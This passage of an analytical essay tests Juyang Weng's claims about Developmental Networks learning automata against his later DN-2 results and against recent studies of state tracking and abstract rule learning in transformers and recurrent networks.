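State equivalence should give this sort of transfer. A sentence with five positions and three synonyms for each has 3⁵ = 243 versions, but an automaton needs only 15 transitions to cover them all. Once the network has learned those 15, it can handle the other sentences without further training, so a perfect score shows that the program worked as intended but is little evidence of how well it would handle ordinary English. Weng and colleagues themselves call the problem hypothetical.

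They also tried three more realistic tasks: working out the sense of a word that is ambiguous without its context, labelling words with their parts of speech, and grouping words into phrases, which linguists call chunking. Weng says the labelling and chunking used text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Interchangeable synonyms are not enough for these tasks, because the same word may need different labels in different sentences and new text keeps bringing combinations that the network was not taught. The essay gives no accuracy for these tasks and no comparison with hidden Markov models, the symbolic method it most often criticizes, so it is hard to judge how relevant the tasks are to the theorems.

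In 2010 Miyan and Weng applied a Where-What Network, a type of DN first built for vision, to early language learning. According to the essay, the network made predictions across categories, and between broader and narrower classes, while it was still learning. Weng describes this as a preliminary version of the network's "thinking", which connects it with Theorem 3. Predicting while learning is the situation that theorem describes, but testing the theorem would require comparing the network's predictions with the maximum-likelihood ones.

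### Experiments with images

For new images, the essay relies mostly on work by Luciw and Weng. One of their networks recognised objects from any angle through 360 degrees. Where-What Network 3 handled several objects at once against natural backgrounds and could find an object given its type or its location. The work on Where-What Network 4 examined the effect of having several internal areas. A 2008 study by Luciw, Weng and Zeng used video to examine how signals from the motor area create expectations about what will appear next. Weng counts this study and Network 4 as further early signs of "thinking", so they belong with Theorem 3, while object recognition is closer to Theorem 2.

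The most definite figures appear in the 2010 emails for the IJCNN panel, in which Weng defended an unpublished manuscript that covered the Where-What Networks. The five test objects were a cat, a pig, a truck, a duck and a car. They could appear at 400 pixel locations, and the viewing angle varied widely, with separate views for training and testing. The network identified the object correctly more than 95% of the time and located it with an average error of less than 1.3 pixels.

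Guessing would identify the object correctly 20% of the time. If the 400 locations form a 20-by-20 square, always choosing its centre would miss by between seven and eight pixels on average. The network clearly learned something that carried over to new views with backgrounds present. This is better evidence of generalisation to images than either theorem provides, since neither guarantees a minimum accuracy. But the test covered only five known objects, and a network that can recognise one truck from new angles may fail with a different truck.

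Weng posted an anonymous review of the manuscript on the panel's page on April 19, 2010. The reviewer complained of an endless number of exaggerated claims, with "only toy example shown, no quantitative results". Weng answered the complaint about quantitative results with the figures above. In response to the complaint about the toy example, he asked whether anyone should expect large tests from the first work of its kind. The reviewer also saw nothing to support the claim that the model outperformed deep belief networks, a leading type of neural network at the time. Weng replied that those networks do not direct attention or handle complex backgrounds. His reply concerns which problems a network can take on and does not provide the evidence of performance the reviewer had asked for.

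Two weeks earlier, the roboticist James Albus had written that a system has to separate an object from its background before it can reason about the object, and that nobody can train a network on every possible background. The pre-response formula supports his point for whole images. If the background lights nine times as many pixels as the object, the cosine with a clean stored image of the object falls to √(1/10), or about 0.32, and a memory that resembles the background may produce a higher pre-response.

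Weng agreed that the concern was valid and said his networks dealt with it through attention. Each neuron responds to a limited part of the image, and signals from the motor area influence which part counts at a given moment. As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a picture contains a cat and a truck that light up the same number of pixels without overlapping. The cosine with each stored image is then 1/√2, about 0.71, so the cat and truck neurons tie on the image alone. If the motor area holds the cat's location, and only the cat neuron stored that location, the cat neuron scores 0.85 and the truck neuron 0.35.

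This answers part of what Albus said, since a network that attends to the right place doesn't have to learn every background, but the network still has to find that place. Weng assumes this step is already done in the simple mode of learning behind the 2011 theorems, where each input is a view of an object already attended to and neurons that respond to backgrounds are suppressed. He lists "thinking" in the presence of complex backgrounds among the tasks for future work.

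All these exchanges concerned manuscripts that preceded the essay, and some of the criticism may have led to improvements. Another reviewer, whose comments Weng posted on April 25, found the model interesting but wanted more precise mathematics, and the 2011 theorems are more precise. Ron Sun asked for proof or plenty of evidence for the broader claim that a single model could take care of everything from neurobiology to social processes, and none of the three theorems proves that claim.

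In one of his messages to the IJCNN panel, Werbos mentioned a more demanding kind of test, an object-recognition database that many competitors used. He said that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had recently done better on it than the classical systems. Weng knew the work and called it good, but replied that their networks did not deal with complex backgrounds and could not pursue changing goals. He did not give a result for his own network on the same database.

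## How to check the claim against later neural networks

In his 2011 essay, Weng made a claim in favor of his own networks and said that nearly all others learned slowly and inexactly and did not abstract well. Both claims can now be compared with later results.

### From automata to Turing machines

A finite automaton has no stack or other place to keep notes, which left one of Minsky's complaints about networks unanswered. Weng proposed an answer in his 2015 paper on Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite controller that reads and writes an unlimited tape one square at a time. Given its current state and the symbol on the tape, the controller picks a next state q, a symbol w to write and a head movement m. Weng treats the triple (q, w, m) as an enlarged state. The controller's rule now maps an enlarged state and an input symbol to another enlarged state, just as a finite automaton's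 rule maps a state and an input to another state. Theorem 1 therefore applies, and a DN can learn the rule. The real world replaces the tape, and the network reads it with sensors and writes on it with motors.

The argument is sound but adds little to Theorem 1, because a Turing machine's controller is finite by definition. The machine is more powerful than a finite automaton because of its tape. A DN that checks nested brackets to any depth needs external storage for its marks and must read them back correctly.

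The enlarged states also require more lessons. A controller with five states and three tape symbols has 15 rules. Each rule can produce a different triple, so there may be 16 enlarged states, including the starting state, and each can occur with any of the three symbols. Because Y neurons match the whole pattern in Z, the DN may need 48 lessons to learn the 15 rules.

The paper is theoretical and omits detailed experimental results. Weng mentions a Where-What Network that could predict from "penguin" that the animal was a non-flying bird, and others that learned from rewards and punishments to forage near a friend and an enemy.

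Weng (2018) developed this further in *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes*. Auto-programming is his term for a brain producing its own procedures, from tying shoelaces to writing a computer program. He extended the automaton so that it can attend to several symbols at once, such as a car and a pedestrian in a street scene. His main theorem is that a DN programs itself for a set of tasks once it has learned those tasks and a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's program from its tape and carries it out.

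Weng only sketches the proof, and the result depends mostly on the theorem's conditions. Running a program is different from writing a new one, and the theorem as stated does not cover tasks the network has not learned. Weng refers readers to a companion paper for early examples.

The 2018 paper is clearer than the essay about what happens when a network runs out of neurons. From then on, Weng writes, it is "no longer error-free", although it remains optimal in the maximum-likelihood sense. This agrees with the earlier example, in which a network that had run out of neurons mistook "young" for "kitten".

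### DN-2 gives up exact matching

Weng, Zheng and Wu (2022) describe a successor network, DN-2, in *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines*, the text of a patent application. They acknowledge weaknesses in the original network, which they call DN-1. It requires "exhaustive teaching" of input and output patterns, and it "behaves poorly" at applying piecemeal lessons to similar settings because it matches those patterns exactly. In 2011, Weng had presented the transfer of piecemeal knowledge as a strength of his network.

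In DN-2, several Y neurons can fire together and connect to one another, and a neuron drops connections whose signals vary too much. Suppose the network is learning to steer along a path. Shadows change from one trip to the next but the edge of the path doesn't, so a neuron that responds to both gradually stops responding to the shadows and keeps responding to the edge. This process is closer to the ordinary meaning of abstraction than state equivalence is, because no teacher has to point out that shadows are irrelevant.

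The change also removes the assumptions behind the three theorems of 2011. Weng and colleagues prove a new theorem that DN-2's weights are maximum-likelihood estimates, given its experience and some hand-picked settings. In the proof, they assign each neuron the region of inputs nearest to it and give inputs outside that region zero probability, which makes the winning neuron the most likely one by construction. The new theorem does not restore the guarantee of error-free learning.

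Unlike the 2011 essay, DN-2 comes with measurements. In one test, it steered along campus paths it had not trained on. Over 1,155 steps, it departed from the user's intention 62 times (5.4%) and made nine unrecoverable errors (0.8%), such as getting stuck or hitting an obstacle. About half the steps were straight ahead. Most errors involved obstacles missing from the training, such as a bicycle in the middle of the lane.

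In a simulated maze, 15 agents learned two routes to a destination and then had to choose the lower-cost one. All 15 succeeded with clean inputs or 5% noise. At 20% noise, only two could chain their skills for the harder route, and none could plan. Choosing a route meant comparing two costs, and the training procedure covered all 169 pairs of costs from 1 to 13. An agent that had learned "less than" from some of the pairs and applied it to the rest would have been better evidence of abstraction.

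In the third test, recognising 44 speech sounds, the average error rate was 5.9% for DN-1 and 1.4% for DN-2. These averages include a test on the training recordings. Without it, the rates are 7.2% and 1.8%, but half of the sequences in the remaining tests also came from those recordings. If all of DN-2's errors were in the new half, its error rate there would be about 3.6%. DN-2 clearly improves on DN-1, but the comparison does not show how either would do against other speech recognition methods.

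The people who built the network reported all these figures. Weng is also an author of every study of the earlier Where-What Networks that the DN-2 text cites, and the Fudan University researchers who contributed experiments were his collaborators. Independent results on a widely used benchmark would be much stronger evidence, and Werbos pointed to that kind of test in 2010.

### Can other networks track a state?

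Most neural networks now learn by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In 2018 Weng called the results of such deep learning impressive but still held that the networks lacked clearly understandable logic, including abstraction.

Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, are the most prominent example. Most are transformers, in which units called attention heads let each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave such models a task that amounts to simulating a finite automaton. The model reads a series of shuffles and must report the order of the objects after each one. With five objects, there are 120 possible orders and 120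 possible shuffles, so the automaton has 14,400 transitions.

The researchers mostly used a model with 160 million weights that had already been trained on ordinary text. During training they supplied the correct order after every shuffle, much as Weng's teacher supplies the state. The models learned to track sequences of up to roughly 100 shuffles, the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond some point.

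Training went through 900,000 sequences 20 times, for a total of 1.8 billion labelled states. Weng's GDN would need only 14,400 lessons to do the task without error. By the essay's standard, it is fair to call these models "slow and inexact."

The models also worked differently from an automaton. Li and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal activity with those from another input and observed how its answer changed. The results fit a method that combines neighbouring shuffles, then combines those combinations, so that each layer doubles the length of sequence covered. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and these tended to do worse on longer sequences. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods.

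*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty. At successive levels, a variable can keep its first value permanently, take a new value, change by a fixed amount (x = x + 5), or swap values with another variable. The fourth level covers finite automata in general. The researchers trained networks with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

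Transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. The Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network unrelated to Weng's GDN, carries a state from one step to the next. It was perfect on the three easier levels, even on sequences 250 times longer than any it had trained on. On swaps, its better version kept working up to about ten times the training length.

Gradient descent can therefore produce networks that follow some automata exactly, far beyond their training examples, so Weng's verdict was too broad. But he was right that carrying a state forward matters. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues turned shuffling tasks into computer code and found a similar divide, with some kinds of recurrent networks doing very well while transformers still failed.

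The benchmark also covers four commercial models from autumn 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones they did no better than chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). A model could avoid the problem by writing a short program to follow the updates, but then the program would be tracking the state instead of the model.

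### Can they learn rules with variables?

State equivalence cannot express a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" for words the automaton has never received as input. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on rules of this kind. Each problem gave two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked the model to complete a third. The researchers drew the items at random from the model's vocabulary, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

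They then looked for the parts of the model responsible and found three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers turn each item into something like a variable, A or B, according to which items match. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and later heads retrieve the item that variable stands for. Switching off the most influential heads in any of these groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least influential heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

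Yang and colleagues also found traces of the particular items in the supposed variables, so the abstraction is imperfect. But nobody built these variables into the model. The result is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary neural networks cannot abstract. The task also goes beyond the essay's definition of abstraction.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a version of the task with one example per problem. They replaced a network's internal code for one rule with its code for the other, and measured how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 10,000 items, the replacement changed the answer to match on almost none of the test problems after training on 200 distinct examples, but on all of them after 100,000.

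A GDN would need far more distinct training examples than a network trained by gradient descent to handle the same vocabulary. Its automaton has to store the first item while it reads the second, which takes a separate transition for each pair, or about 100 million in all. Gradient descent is slow at learning a small automaton, but here it needs fewer examples because the network learns a rule that covers all the pairs.

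A network can score well without having learned such a rule. In another experiment, Li and Webb let each item appear only as A or only as B during training. The networks still answered ordinary test problems almost perfectly, but swapping their internal codes had almost no effect. With a vocabulary of 100 items, these networks also failed when the researchers reversed the items' roles. More varied training data produced the rule-like codes, even in a simple network without attention. The small networks only partly reproduced what Yang's group had found, because they applied the rule by a different mechanism.

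### Do today's models meet the essay's standard?

The strongest evidence that "neural networks do not abstract well" is no longer a reasonable description of some current systems comes from mathematics. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, unlike the determinant, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

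But Weng also required that networks make no errors. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A GDN that has learned an automaton gives the right answer every time, though only for inputs it was taught to recognise.

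It is less clear whether language models count as emergent in Weng's sense. Their internal codes are learned, and in 2015 Weng still classed feed-forward networks as emergent. But language models learn from human writing, which already divides the world into named concepts, and they do not start by sensing and acting in the world. In 2018 Weng distinguished his approach from systems that go from pixels to "handcrafted text". However, a DN also gets its categories from people, through its teacher.

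Language models also reason by writing out intermediate steps, which then become part of their input. Weng's Turing machine argument relies on a similar arrangement, in which a network writes marks outside itself and reads them back. So although written reasoning might look like a return to symbolic AI, it should not disqualify a language model if such marks do not disqualify a DN.

### The post-selection objection

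Weng has since raised another objection to deep learning, about a practice he calls post-selection. He argues that developers train many networks with different random starting weights or settings and report the one that does best on the test data. Its score is then a poor guide to how well a network will do on new data.

Suppose 20 networks would each get 90% of questions right in the long run, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, the highest score will be nearly 92% on average, although the network that gets it is no better than the others. The usual safeguard is to choose a network using one set of questions and report its score on another, which works only if the second set plays no part in the choice.

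The objection affects some of the evidence here more than the rest. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives models trained on general text their best score across six ways of presenting each problem. This favours the models, yet they still performed at chance on swaps. Li and Webb averaged over several training runs, and their network without attention gave the same result in all five. Post-selection cannot inflate a mathematical proof, because a correct proof is valid however many attempts failed before it.

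To judge DN-2's scores, a reader would also need to know how many combinations of settings its designers tried. They picked the growth rate, the number of neurons and the number of simultaneous winners by hand, and DN-2's optimality theorem takes these values as given.
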